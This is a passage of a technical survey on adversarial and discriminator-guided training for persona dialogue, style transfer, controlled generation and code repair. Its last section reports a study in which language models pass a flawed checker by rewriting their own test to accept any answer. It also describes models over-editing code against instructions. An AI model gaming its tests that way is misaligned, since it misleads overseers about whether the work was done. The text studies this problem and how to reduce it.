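In the sitcom example, phredGAN-a's discriminator rewards the generator for making Ann sarcastic 90% of the time, whereas phredGAN-d's classifier rewards it for making her sarcastic in every line. An ideal classifier gives Ann a probability of 0.9 after a sarcastic line and 0.1 after a friendly one, so the loss is 0.11 for the sarcastic line and 2.30 for the friendly one. phredGAN-d's discriminator does not prevent this exaggeration, because half of all lines are still sarcastic if Ann is always sarcastic and Ben never is. Only the likelihood term pushes Ann's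 rate of sarcasm back towards 90%.

### Where each version of phredGAN did better

Olabiyi and colleagues used two datasets. The first had only 5,008 lines, spoken by twelve characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *Friends*, so they pretrained the models on 240,000 short film dialogues. The second had 1.85 million technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, with only two speaker labels, asker and helper.

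The evaluation compared phredGAN with four systems. The speaker model is an earlier likelihood-trained generator with a vector for each speaker, and the speaker-addressee model also accounts for who is being addressed. PHRED is phredGAN's generator without adversarial training, while hredGAN has adversarial training but no speaker labels. Three crowdworkers ranked the replies to 200 contexts by relevance, informativeness and persona together. The ratings run from 0 to 1.

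| System | TV: perplexity | TV: human rating | Ubuntu: perplexity | Ubuntu: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker model | 22.1 | 0.56 | 28.3 | 0.42 |
| Speaker-addressee model | 23.1 | 0.54 | 26.1 | 0.46 |
| hredGAN | 28.2 | 0.51 | 48.2 | 0.59 |
| PHRED | 30.9 | 0.37 | 34.7 | 0.44 |
| phredGAN-a | 25.1 | 0.61 | 31.3 | 0.49 |
| phredGAN-d | 28.2 | 0.43 | 28.7 | 0.58 |

phredGAN-a did best with the television characters, and phredGAN-d was the better of the two on Ubuntu. Olabiyi and colleagues explain that a classifier can easily tell an asker from a helper, but has trouble telling twelve characters apart and so gives the generator poor feedback. They recommend phredGAN-a when speakers are hard to distinguish and phredGAN-d when they are easy to distinguish.

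The evidence that either version improves persona is weaker. On television dialogue, phredGAN-a led the speaker model by 0.06, about one standard error. On Ubuntu, hredGAN matched phredGAN-d without being given the speaker's identity, probably because the conversation already makes the roles clear. phredGAN-a clearly beat PHRED on television dialogue and raised the share of distinct word pairs from 2.5% to 19.0%. But PHRED had no noise to vary its replies and no discriminator to choose among them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

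Some samples show distinct voices. When Sheldon asks "Do you like me?", phredGAN-a answers as Penny with "No, you don't understand. You're an idiot." and as Leonard with "Yes?". The speaker model gave the same reply for all four characters tested. But a higher discriminator score does not necessarily mean a stronger persona. In the first phredGAN paper, the discriminator gave a score of 0.17 to one of Penny's candidate replies, "Okay, I'm sorry. I'm not really even like that.", and 0.07 to another, "Okay." The first reply is more informative, but neither is recognisably Penny.

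### A generator for each class

Wang and Wan (2018), in *SentiGAN*, trained a separate generator for each sentiment, with one discriminator for all of them. With two sentiments, the discriminator sorts sentences into real positive, real negative and generated. If $p_i$ is the distribution of real sentences in class $i$ and $p_g$ that of generated ones, the optimal score for class $i$ is

$$D_i(x) = \frac{p_i(x)}{\sum_j p_j(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

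Suppose a complaint makes up 1% of positive reviews, 9% of negative ones and 5% of generated text. An ordinary discriminator trained on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews gives it a 0.5 probability of being real. SentiGAN's discriminator gives it a probability of only $0.01/0.15$, or 0.07, of being a real positive review, so the positive generator learns to avoid it even though it sounds human.

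Wang and Wan checked sentences of up to 15 words with a separate sentiment classifier. On film reviews, the classifier found the intended sentiment in 89% of real sentences and 88.5% of SentiGAN's. Training each generator with its own discriminator lowered this to 80.3%, which suggests that contrast with the other class helped. A single adversarial generator that took the sentiment as an input reached 82.2%. Likelihood training reached 62.2%, which is surprisingly low for models trained on sentences of one sentiment at a time, so that baseline may have been weak.

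*ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) used this design to generate training examples for toxicity classifiers, which often have too few real ones. Language models with safety training tend to refuse requests for toxic text or give bland replies. ToxiGAN therefore uses a language model only to write neutral sentences, and trains a small recurrent generator for each type of toxic text. Its discriminator has a class for each type, plus one for neutral text and one for generated text.

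Training alternates between two losses. In the toxicity step, the generator minimises

$$\max_{n \in B} \cos\big(\Phi(\hat y), \Phi(n)\big),$$

where $B$ is a pool of neutral sentences and $\Phi$ turns a sentence into a vector. This moves the generated sentence $\hat y$ away from the most similar neutral one. Gibberish is also unlike neutral text, so the authenticity step minimises $1 - D_i(\hat y)$, which rewards text that the discriminator takes for a real example of toxic class $i$. Li, Fillies and Paschke alternate the steps because the sizes of the two losses change during training, which makes a fixed weighting hard to choose.

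They kept half of the labelled training data from each of four hate-speech datasets and replaced the rest with generated text. They trained two standard language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. The table shows the average F1 score for toxic posts, which combines the share of toxic posts detected with the share of flagged posts that are actually toxic.

| Text added to the training data | BERT | RoBERTa |
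|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| ToxiGAN without neutral sentences or toxicity step | 44.3 | 47.0 |
| ToxiGAN without toxicity step | 45.7 | 47.8 |
| Full ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Best other method | 45.6 | 47.9 |
| Real posts with labels | 46.4 | 48.8 |

ToxiGAN's examples were about as useful as real ones on average. But the version without neutral sentences, which is essentially SentiGAN, added only 0.3 and 0.6 points. Most of the improvement came from the neutral sentences and the toxicity step, whose loss does not use the discriminator. ToxiGAN's margins over the best other methods were also small, and it did not beat them on every dataset. With RoBERTa on one dataset, examples from the language model Mistral led to a score of 44.2, compared with 41.6 for ToxiGAN. Li, Fillies and Paschke did not have people assess the generated text, so the results show its value as training data,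 not how convincing it is.

### Hiding a speaker's persona

A chatbot can also reveal a persona that its user wants to keep private. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, fine-tuned a GPT-2 chatbot on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people with short profiles. They then trained a small network, the attacker, to infer which of 4,332 profile sentences, such as "I am a vegan", a message expressed, using the chatbot's representation of that message. The attacker was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for always guessing the most common sentence. The chatbot had picked up this information while learning to predict words, although nobody had trained it to identify personas.

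The defence trains the chatbot alongside an attribute adversary that simulates the attacker. One loss pushes the adversary's prediction towards equal probabilities for all 4,332 sentences, and another trains the chatbot to increase the adversary's errors. Li, Song and Fan then froze the chatbot and trained a new attacker, whose accuracy was only 0.5%. This attacker predicted "My favorite color is blue" for most messages.

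The replies' variety and word overlap with human replies hardly changed, but perplexity rose from 14.8 to 19.7. The defence was also less complete when the attacker had an easier task. Li, Song and Fan grouped the profile sentences into eight topics, such as food and jobs, and withheld three of them from the defender. The attacker's accuracy fell from 72% to 30%, still above the 23% for always guessing the most common topic. The defence protects only the chatbot's internal representations, so anyone who can read the message "I am a vegan" still learns that the speaker is a vegan.

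### Rewarding consistency directly

Developers can now describe a persona in a prompt, but the model may drift from it. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers could weaken models' ability to stay in character, though it made their performance more stable across personas.

*Enhancing Persona Consistency for LLMs' Role-Playing using Persona-Aware Contrastive Learning* (Ji, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to prefer the answer it gives with a character's profile over the one it gives without it. The rejected answer is often fluent but out of character, and a discriminator trained to tell human text from machine text never learns to reject such answers. The method needs neither a discriminator nor human preference labels.

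Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, used a language model as a judge and turned its verdicts into rewards. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to simulate a chat partner, a student and a therapy patient. They defined three measures of consistency:

- *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona description.
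- *Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that contradict none of the speaker's earlier ones.
- *Q&A consistency* is the share of questions about the persona that get the same answer from the conversation as from the description.

The reward was prompt-to-line consistency, partly because line-to-line consistency can stay high when a speaker drifts into a different persona and sticks to it. The simulator learned first by imitating sample conversations, then by policy gradient. The table shows prompt-to-line scores for new conversations.

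| Role | Before | Imitation | With consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 |

Abdulhai and colleagues report that their method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. That figure seems to come from the chat partner's score, which rose by 58.5%. The share of inconsistent lines fell further, by 95% for the chat partner, 97% for the student and 72% for the patient. Imitation alone was enough for the chat partner, and the reward added almost nothing, but the reward made a large difference for the student and the patient.

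A model can still earn a high score for the wrong behaviour. One simulated patient, Henry, hides his feelings behind jokes. After several questions from the therapist, he admits he is afraid of "getting exposed", and the judge marks the line as inconsistent with his persona. A real patient might well open up too, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may penalise justified changes. In a separate evaluation of ten conversations per role, the trained patient scored only 40% for adaptivity. Judges can also be wrong about the persona itself. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) argues that a single overall verdict is error-prone, and reports more accurate and stable results from separately scoring how a speaker frames the task, relates to the listener and uses language.

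A discriminator trained on real conversations could detect faults that these measures miss. A patient who mentions their anxiety in every line fits the description, but a discriminator could learn that real patients do not talk that way. It could also learn habits that no description mentions, such as hesitation or sentence length. However, a low score would not show whether a reply was out of character or just too long. The discriminator might also miss a contradiction if each line sounds natural, such as when a speaker mentions a son and later claims to have no children.

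The discriminator would also need conversations from people who match the persona. Abdulhai and colleagues' patients, including Henry, were invented by a language model, so there are no real transcripts of them. A discriminator trained on other patients' conversations without their profiles could make Henry sound more like the average patient.

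## Can adversarial training separate style from content?

Turning a positive review into a negative one is harder than writing a negative review from scratch, because everything except the sentiment has to stay the same. This would be an ordinary translation problem if there were enough pairs of sentences that differed only in style, but such pairs are rare. Researchers usually have one collection of positive sentences and another of negative ones, with no pairing between them. Learning to rewrite from such collections is called *unpaired style transfer*.

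John and colleagues note that the definition of style is vague and that researchers often start with sentiment because it is convenient. But changing "consistently slow" to "consistently fast" reverses the claim about a restaurant, so these systems try to preserve something closer to a sentence's topic than its meaning. Fu and colleagues also tried a task nearer to a pure change of style, turning the titles of scientific papers into news headlines and vice versa.

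Adversarial training seemed suited to separating style from content, which researchers call *disentanglement*. If an encoder could represent the content without any information about the style, a generator could combine that representation with any style the user wanted.

### Matching two populations of sentences

*Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (Shen, Lei and colleagues, 2017) assumes that two collections of text, one in each style, cover the same content in the same proportions. An encoder turns each sentence into a content vector, and a generator rebuilds the sentence from that vector and a style label. Giving the generator the other label rewrites the sentence in the other style.

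Their first design adds an adversary that tries to predict which collection a sentence came from using its content vector. This is the usual objective for hiding an attribute, with reconstruction as the main task. A separate classifier classified only 48.3% of the rewritten restaurant reviews as having the new sentiment.

The second design, *cross-alignment*, checks the rewritten sentences instead. One discriminator compares real positive sentences with negative sentences that the generator has made positive, and another does the same in the opposite direction. As in professor forcing, the discriminators take the generator's hidden states as input. Cross-alignment raised the accuracy to 78.4%.

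Matching populations does not guarantee that each sentence keeps its content. Suppose that half the sentences in both collections are about food and half are about service. A system that turns "the food is good" into "the service is bad", and "the service is good" into "the food is bad", produces the right mixture of complaints. Reconstruction doesn't rule this out, because the same content vector could stand for food in one style and service in the other. If 70% of the sentences were about food, the swap would produce too many complaints about service, and a discriminator could detect it. Shen and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified numerical model. When the content in that model follows a simple bell curve, some changes of style cannot be recovered, but they can be when the content has a more complex distribution.

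They also tested the method on a word code for which the correct decoding was known. They replaced every word in 200,000 review sentences with a code word, then trained the system on these and 200,000 different, ordinary sentences. Cross-alignment decoded new sentences with a BLEU score of 57.4, compared with 7.2 for the first design and 97.2 for a translation system trained on pairs. Population matching can therefore recover much of the correct correspondence, at least when the two styles differ only by a fixed substitution of words.

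### Satisfying a classifier instead

Hu and colleagues trained their generator to satisfy an attribute classifier, not to fool an adversary. They also required the encoder to recover the rest of the representation from the generated sentence, so that other qualities would not change along with the sentiment. With this constraint, switching the sentiment code turned "the acting is uniformly bad either" into "the performances are uniformly good", whereas without it, "the acting is bad" became "the movie is so much fun".

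Shen and colleagues compared this system with cross-alignment on restaurant reviews. The classifier-guided system changed the sentiment more often (83.5% against 78.4%), and human judges found its sentences more fluent. But the judges rated the two systems about equally successful at reversing the sentiment while keeping the rest of the meaning (41.0% against 41.5%). For example, the classifier-guided system rewrote "my goodness it was so gross" as "my husband's steak was phenomenal", while cross-alignment wrote "my goodness was so awesome".

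### One content vector, different generators

Fu and colleagues trained an adversary on the content vector with the entropy objective and compared two ways of adding a style back. The *multi-decoder* model has a separate generator for each style, while the *style-embedding* model has one generator that receives a learned vector for the style.

The experiments measured *transfer strength*, the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the new style, and *content preservation*, the similarity between the average, minimum and maximum word vectors of the input and output sentences. On titles and headlines, the smallest multi-decoder model changed the style 99% of the time, with a preservation score of 0.83. Style-embedding models changed it 27% to 60% of the time, with scores of 0.94 to 0.90. An ordinary autoencoder, trained only to reproduce its input, scored 0.98 and changed almost nothing.

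The multi-decoder and style-embedding models all used the adversary, so the difference between them came from the generators. Even unrelated texts score high on content preservation. Two random titles average 0.61 and two random product reviews average 0.86, which leaves little room to distinguish a faithful rewrite from an unrelated review. The multi-decoder model rewrote the headline "luxury fashion takes on fitness technology" as the paper title "foreign banking carbon on fitness technology".

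### One review through a divided representation

John and colleagues split the representation into a style vector of 8 numbers and a content vector of 128. During training, the sentence "the food is excellent and the service is exceptional" goes through these steps:

1. The encoder reads the sentence and produces both vectors.
2. One classifier learns to predict "positive" from the style vector. Another learns to predict content words such as "food" and "service" from the content vector.
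3. Two adversaries attempt the reverse. One looks for the sentiment in the content vector, and the other looks for the content words in the style vector. The encoder learns to make both uncertain.
4. The generator learns to rebuild the sentence from the two vectors together.

The loss that trains the encoder and generator is

$$L = L_{\text{rebuild}} + 10\,L_{\text{sentiment}} + 3\,L_{\text{words}} - H_{\text{sentiment}} - 0.03\,H_{\text{words}},$$

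where the two $L$ terms after the first are the classifiers' losses and the $H$ terms are the entropies of the adversaries' predictions.

To make the review negative, the system keeps the review's content vector and replaces the style vector with the average style vector of all negative training sentences. One version wrote "the food was a bit bad but the staff was exceptional", which keeps both topics but reverses only one of the opinions. A second version, which adds random variation to the vectors during training, wrote "the food was bland and i am not thrilled with this", which is negative throughout but doesn't mention the service.

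John and colleagues measured content by *word overlap*, the number of content words shared by the original and the rewrite divided by the number in either. If "food", "service" and "staff" are the only content words here, the first rewrite scores 1/3 and the second 1/2. The measure counts "staff" as an error, so it penalises replacing "service" with "staff" more than leaving out the service.

They also removed parts of the loss to see what each contributed. The table shows the results of the second version on restaurant reviews.

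| Losses besides reconstruction | Transfer accuracy | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Sentiment classifier | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Sentiment adversary | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.17 |
| Both, plus the two word losses | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The adversary clearly helped change the sentiment, but it also removed some of the content. Adding it to the classifier cut the overlap from 0.33 to 0.17, and adding the word losses restored it. John and colleagues did not test the word classifier and the word adversary separately, so it is unknown how much of that recovery came from the word adversary.

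### Why either score can be gamed

A system can get perfect transfer accuracy by answering every positive review with "the food was awful", or perfect content preservation by copying its input. Copying only some inputs is harder to notice. John and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues' style-embedding model returned the source sentence unchanged 24% of the time, which inflated its content scores.

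*Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (Subramanian, Lample and colleagues, 2018) scored these systems on restaurant reviews that people had also rewritten by hand. BLEU measures overlap with the human rewrites, and lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| System | Accuracy | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 13% | 30.6 | 40.6 |
| Retrieving an existing sentence | 81% | 1.3 | 7.4 |
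| Style-embedding | 18% | 16.7 | 56.1 |
| Multi-decoder | 52% | 11.3 | 90.1 |
| Cross-alignment | 72% | 6.8 | 53.0 |
| Hu and colleagues' classifier | 85% | 20.6 | 232.0 |

Copying the input has the highest BLEU score in the table because people change only a few words when they rewrite a review. Retrieval has the best perplexity and nearly the best accuracy, but its sentences have almost nothing in common with the human rewrites.

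The last two rows also disagree with the earlier comparison, in which human judges found the classifier-guided system's rewrites more fluent than cross-alignment's, but the classifier-guided rewrites had little in common with the source. Hu and colleagues later released a version of their code adapted for style transfer, so the two tests may have used different versions. A sample in *Style Transformer* (2019) fits the newer scores. Given a complaint about service "among the worst i have encountered", the classifier-guided system changed only one word, replacing "worst" with "randy".

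### What the adversary left behind

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether an adversary had removed the sentiment from the content vectors. They trained models like Fu and colleagues', varying the weight $\lambda$ on the adversarial loss. Then they froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same architecture as the adversary, to predict the sentiment from the content vectors.

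| Weight $\lambda$ | Adversary's accuracy during training | Post-hoc classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| 0.1 | 57.6% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| 10 | 51.9% | 85.2% |

At a weight of 0.1, the adversary did little better than chance, yet the new classifier recovered the sentiment as well as it would have without an adversary. Even at a weight of 10, the new classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a classifier that read the sentences themselves.

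This is probably because the encoder only has to defeat the adversary in its current state, which it can do by encoding the sentiment in a pattern the adversary hasn't learned yet. When training stops, the pattern stops changing, and a new classifier has time to learn it.

John and colleagues had reported a much better result. A new classifier correctly predicted the sentiment of restaurant reviews from their content vectors only 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common sentiment. Their training also gave the encoder less incentive to keep sentiment in the content vector, since the generator already received it from the style vector. But they tested only with logistic regression, which can miss patterns that a neural network would find. On product reviews, even logistic regression was right 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing and about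 82% using the style vector, so the content vectors still provided more than half of the style vector's improvement over guessing.

### Rewriting without an adversary

If the sentiment was still in the content vector, removing it cannot have been necessary for the rewriting that these models did achieve. Subramanian and colleagues therefore dropped the adversary and let the generator learn to override the old attribute. They used *back-translation*, a technique from machine translation. Suppose the model rewrites "the food is excellent" as a negative sentence and produces "the food is awful". It then receives "the food is awful" with the label "positive" and learns to write the original sentence. The loss is

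$$-\log p(x \mid \tilde{x}, y),$$

where $x$ is the original, $y$ its label and $\tilde{x}$ the model's own rewrite. The target is always a sentence that a person wrote, so this is ordinary likelihood training, and no gradient has to pass through the words of $\tilde{x}$. A second loss trains the model to repair sentences with missing or shuffled words, which teaches it to write fluently and to use the label when a word such as "excellent" is missing.

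The model also merges the vectors of neighbouring words before passing them to the generator, which otherwise tends to copy word by word. Wider merging makes the attribute easier to change but loses more content. Different settings gave an accuracy of 87% with a BLEU of 14.6, 85% with 24.2, and 74% with 31.2. The middle setting, which had a perplexity of 26.5, matched the best accuracy among the earlier systems in the table and beat their best BLEU. Crowdworkers preferred the new model to DeleteAndRetrieve, a strong non-adversarial system, 54% to 21%.

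Subramanian and colleagues' own adversarial model had a simpler generator than their new model and no back-translation, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary. Their ablation does this by adding an adversary to the new model. On full-length reviews, the addition barely changed accuracy (86% instead of 87%) but cut word overlap with the input from 54.5 to 45.5. On the short reviews with human rewrites, it lowered accuracy from 80% to 78% and BLEU from 25.8 to 25.1. Removing back-translation from the full model lowered those two scores much further, to 69% and 16.4. Crowdworkers did prefer the separate adversarial model to DeleteAndRetrieve, 38% to 30%, but back-translation made the adversary unnecessary.

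Neither approach was very effective at changing an attribute that is only weakly present in the text. When the models rewrote reviews to change the apparent gender of the author, a classifier detected the new gender in 59% of reviews with back-translation and 58.5% with the adversary, compared with 50% for copying. In a social media example, changing the label from "male" to "female" turned a beard that makes you look like a Viking into hair that makes you look like a mermaid. The model had learned which subjects go with each label, so here it could change the "style" only by changing the content.

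The survey *Text Style Transfer* (2020) reports that after this work, researchers began to pursue style transfer without disentangling style from content. *Style Transformer* attributes its better content preservation to not assuming a disentangled representation.

### Choosing a style for a chatbot's reply

Style transfer must change a sentence's style and preserve its content, but a chatbot that writes a new reply has no source sentence to preserve. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) controlled 217 styles, from "sympathetic" to "businesslike", without adversarial training. They trained a style classifier on labelled conversations about images and used it to label ordinary conversations. Then they fine-tuned a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on those conversations, with the style's name added to the dialogue history.

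They compared this with PPLM, which leaves the chatbot's weights alone and uses a classifier's gradient to adjust its internal activations before each word. In a test where guessing would give about 0.5%, a classifier recognised the intended style in 7.1% of the fine-tuned model's replies and 1.7% of PPLM's. With only two styles, very positive and very negative, the scores were closer, at 82% for the fine-tuned model and 77% for PPLM. The fine-tuned model took 1.7 seconds per reply, and PPLM took 46.

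The low percentages partly reflect how much the 217 styles overlap, since the classifier was right about only 13% of the human-written test lines. Human judges had the easier task of picking the style from five options after a conversation. They were right 35% of the time when the main version of the model had received a style and 18% when it had not. Giving the model a style also lowered ratings of how human its replies seemed, from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5. Style also affected what the model said. After a remark about listening to Bach, the "knowledgeable" version replied that he was born in Bavaria, although he was born in Thuringia.

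### Trained control against prompting

Today the simplest way to get a style is to ask a language model for it. Lorandi and Belz, in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, compared prompting with systems trained for control. They ran twelve systems on the same inputs and averaged the results of three classifiers, since a single classifier can mislead. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported.

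The table shows how often the generated text had the requested sentiment or topic. Prior CTG learns prefixes that steer a language model. GeDi compares how likely each next word is under the requested attribute and under its opposite. DisCup learns prompts using an attribute classifier.

| System | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
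| LLaMa2 70B, prompted | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B, prompted | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% |

Given a plain instruction, LLaMa2 came within two points of the best of the trained systems on sentiment but was almost 29 points behind on topic. Adding two examples to the prompt lowered the scores of both prompted models. GeDi moves into first place on both attributes when the three classifiers vote instead of having their scores averaged, so the order at the top is uncertain. None of these systems trains its generator to fool an adversary. Any classifier they use guides the text towards the attribute, as in Hu and colleagues' design.

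The comparison probably understates what prompting can do now, because Lorandi and Belz chose their systems from a literature search in September 2023 and both prompted models date from that year. The results are also a poor guide to rewriting, because the systems continued a text freely and could score well without preserving any content. The stronger argument for trained control is that it works with smaller models. The three best systems on sentiment run on versions of GPT-2 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the prompted LLaMa2 has 70 billion. But prompting needs no labelled examples and works for any style the user can describe.

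## Can a discriminator teach human style without lowering task performance?

A bug fix has to pass its tests, and a programmer has to review it. Review is easier when the fix leaves the rest of the code unchanged, but tests don't measure that. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a function with a one-line bug. The model's fix passed all five tests, but it deleted five lines and added 60.

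Training on test results can make unnecessary editing worse. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing. Its pass rate on new bugs rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but the share of its edited lines that were necessary for the repair fell from 36% to 30%. It also left only 19% of bug-free programs unchanged, down from 31% before training.

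Likelihood training on human fixes has the opposite problem. Every example shows that fixes are small, but the model must infer which small change is correct. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines the two signals in a method called Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL).

### Multiplying correctness by resemblance

VARL's reward for an output $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

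$$R(x,y) = C(x,y)\, D(\phi(y), x),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the human demonstrations.

The *feature map* $\phi$ determines what the discriminator can compare. For bug fixing, it removes the model's reasoning and keeps the code, because the human examples contain no reasoning. For stories, it replaces the text with a short description of plot, characters and style. Two outputs with the same features get the same score, so copying a human habit that the feature map leaves out doesn't raise the generator's score.

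Suppose the model writes three fixes for the same bug:

| Fix | Passes tests | $D$ | Reward from tests only | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit, correct | Yes | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Full rewrite, correct | Yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Small edit, wrong | No | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. When the reward is the test result alone, the average is 0.67, so training makes the rewrite and the correct small edit more likely by the same amount. When the reward is the test result multiplied by the discriminator's score, the average is 0.23, and only the correct small edit is above it. The wrong fix looks the most human, but its reward is zero because it fails the tests.

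Damani and colleagues argue that the product puts correctness first, since style counts only once an output has passed. This is true for a single output, but a model's average reward is its pass rate multiplied by the average score of its passing outputs. Rewrites that pass 90% of the time and score 0.1 have an average reward of 0.09, while small edits that pass only 60% of the time but score 0.5 have an average reward of 0.30. The product can therefore favour the edits that fail more often, so experiments are needed to determine whether VARL lowers task performance.

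The product also can't use the raw discriminator score, which GAD uses as its reward, because that score can be negative. For example, a probability of 0.1 corresponds to a raw score of −2.2. A correct fix that looked this machine-written would receive −2.2, while a wrong fix would receive 0, so the reward would favor wrong fixes. Using the probability instead keeps every reward between 0 and 1.

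The discriminator trains only on outputs that pass the check. Otherwise it could tell the model's writing from human writing by spotting wrong answers, which the checker already does. Damani and colleagues train it for 20 steps before the generator starts learning, and skip its updates while its accuracy on the latest outputs is above 80%. Half of its generated examples are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all passing outputs so far.

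### Bug fixes that look like human ones

The first experiment used 22,000 buggy programs from programming competitions, each with a human fix, and 500 more for testing. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the discriminator began as a copy of it. The comparison included likelihood training on the human fixes, training on test results alone, and a version of VARL with no tests in the reward.

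VARL raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%, and its edits were about as large as human ones. Training on test results alone reached about the same share, but the model rewrote programs from scratch despite an instruction in the prompt not to. Likelihood training and VARL without tests both kept edits small but struggled to fix more bugs.

One test program contained two mistakes. It stored the result of Python's `.sort()`, which returns nothing, and it used `^` for powers instead of `**`. The likelihood-trained model corrected only the power operator, so the program still failed. The model trained on tests replaced the whole program with a different method, which was also wrong. VARL corrected both mistakes and left nearly everything else unchanged.

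However, edit size is easy to measure, so a discriminator may not be necessary here. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan and colleagues added a hand-written score to the test reward. It gives credit for the bugs a model repairs and for the share of its edited lines that were needed for those repairs. Their 4-billion-parameter model passed 55.3% of tasks, about the same as with tests alone, and its average edit fell from 13.8 lines to 3.0. It also left 48% of correct programs unchanged, though it had seen none in training. The method needs a known correct repair for each training bug, but VARL also needs a human fix for each. The two papers used different models and bugs, so their pass rates are not comparable.

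An instruction also helps, at least with stronger models. Zhu and colleagues asked models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", which cut unnecessary editing by about a third and raised the average pass rate by 2.3 points across 50 model settings.

### Stories that are not all ominous

Fiction is harder to score with hand-written rules. Damani and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 writing prompts from Reddit, each paired with a highly rated human story. Because stories have no correct answer, they replaced the checker with a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. An output passed if Gemini ranked it above the human story. The final test, on 200 prompts, used a stronger model, GPT-5.5, to make the comparison with different instructions.

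VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on Gemini's preference alone did slightly better, but it narrowed the range of stories. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from people or the other methods. For a prompt about humans building a portal to the realm of elves and dwarves, this model wrote that the portal "vomited forth a vast, sprawling river of humanity", while VARL's story began, "Kao had never been much of an engineer."

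GPT-5.5 labelled each story on 15 features, including tone, genre and pacing, to measure the range. The labels for VARL's stories were more varied than those for the preference-trained model's, and closer to the human mix. This partly tests what VARL was trained on, because its discriminator read descriptions that also covered tone, wordiness and richness of detail. The descriptions assessed coherence and originality too, so the discriminator could reward quality as well as style. The win rate of 22% is also far below the 50% that would mean parity with the human writers.

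The feature map mattered a great deal. When the discriminator read the stories themselves, it relied heavily on their length. The generator changed the length in response, the discriminator adjusted, and story length swung up and down during training. Gemini's preference for the stories was also lower than when the discriminator read descriptions. Kannan and Vinyals found in 2017 that their email discriminator also relied on length. Descriptions hide most of the difference in length because they allow at most three sentences on each of five topics, however long the story is.

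### When the checker can be cheated

The third experiment used a flawed checker. Its task, from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), is to combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, the model can make 56 from 2, 29 and 54 with (54/2) + 29. It returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks it, so it can pass by rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate, untouched test shows whether it solved the puzzle.

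The demonstrations here came from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, so this experiment tests imitation of another model, not of people. One in ten demonstrations contained cheating, far more than the roughly 1.2% that Khalifa and colleagues found was enough to make several models cheat in later reward training. Their most affected model, with 7 billion parameters, ended up cheating 96% of the time.

Damani and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 15,000 demonstrations and then applied each method. On 800 new puzzles, VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, close to the accuracy of a model trained with the untouched test. The VARL model cheated about 1% of the time, while models trained on the flawed test alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty.

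A rough calculation shows why the KL penalty failed. Suppose the starting model cheats in 1% of its outputs. A model that always cheats in the same ways has a KL divergence from it of $\log 100$, or 4.6, summed over the whole output. At the largest coefficient in the experiment, 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while cheating earns a reward of 1. The discriminator can instead lower the reward for cheating directly.

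The product also works better than the sum here, because multiplying by a low discriminator score shrinks the point that the flawed test awards for cheating, while adding the score leaves that point intact. Suppose the model solves 20% of puzzles when it tries honestly, and the discriminator gives honest outputs 0.6 and cheating ones 0.02. With the sum, an honest attempt earns $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80$ on average, and cheating earns $1 + 0.02 = 1.02$ every time. With the product, an honest attempt earns $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ on average, and cheating earns $1 \times 0.02 = 0.02$.

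In the experiments, the choice between a product and a weighted sum made a large difference on this task but very little in bug fixing, where tests are harder to cheat and both forms favour small correct edits. For bug fixing, Zhan and colleagues combined test results with the share of edited lines that were needed. The product and the weighted sum had almost identical pass rates, at 52.6% and 52.3%.

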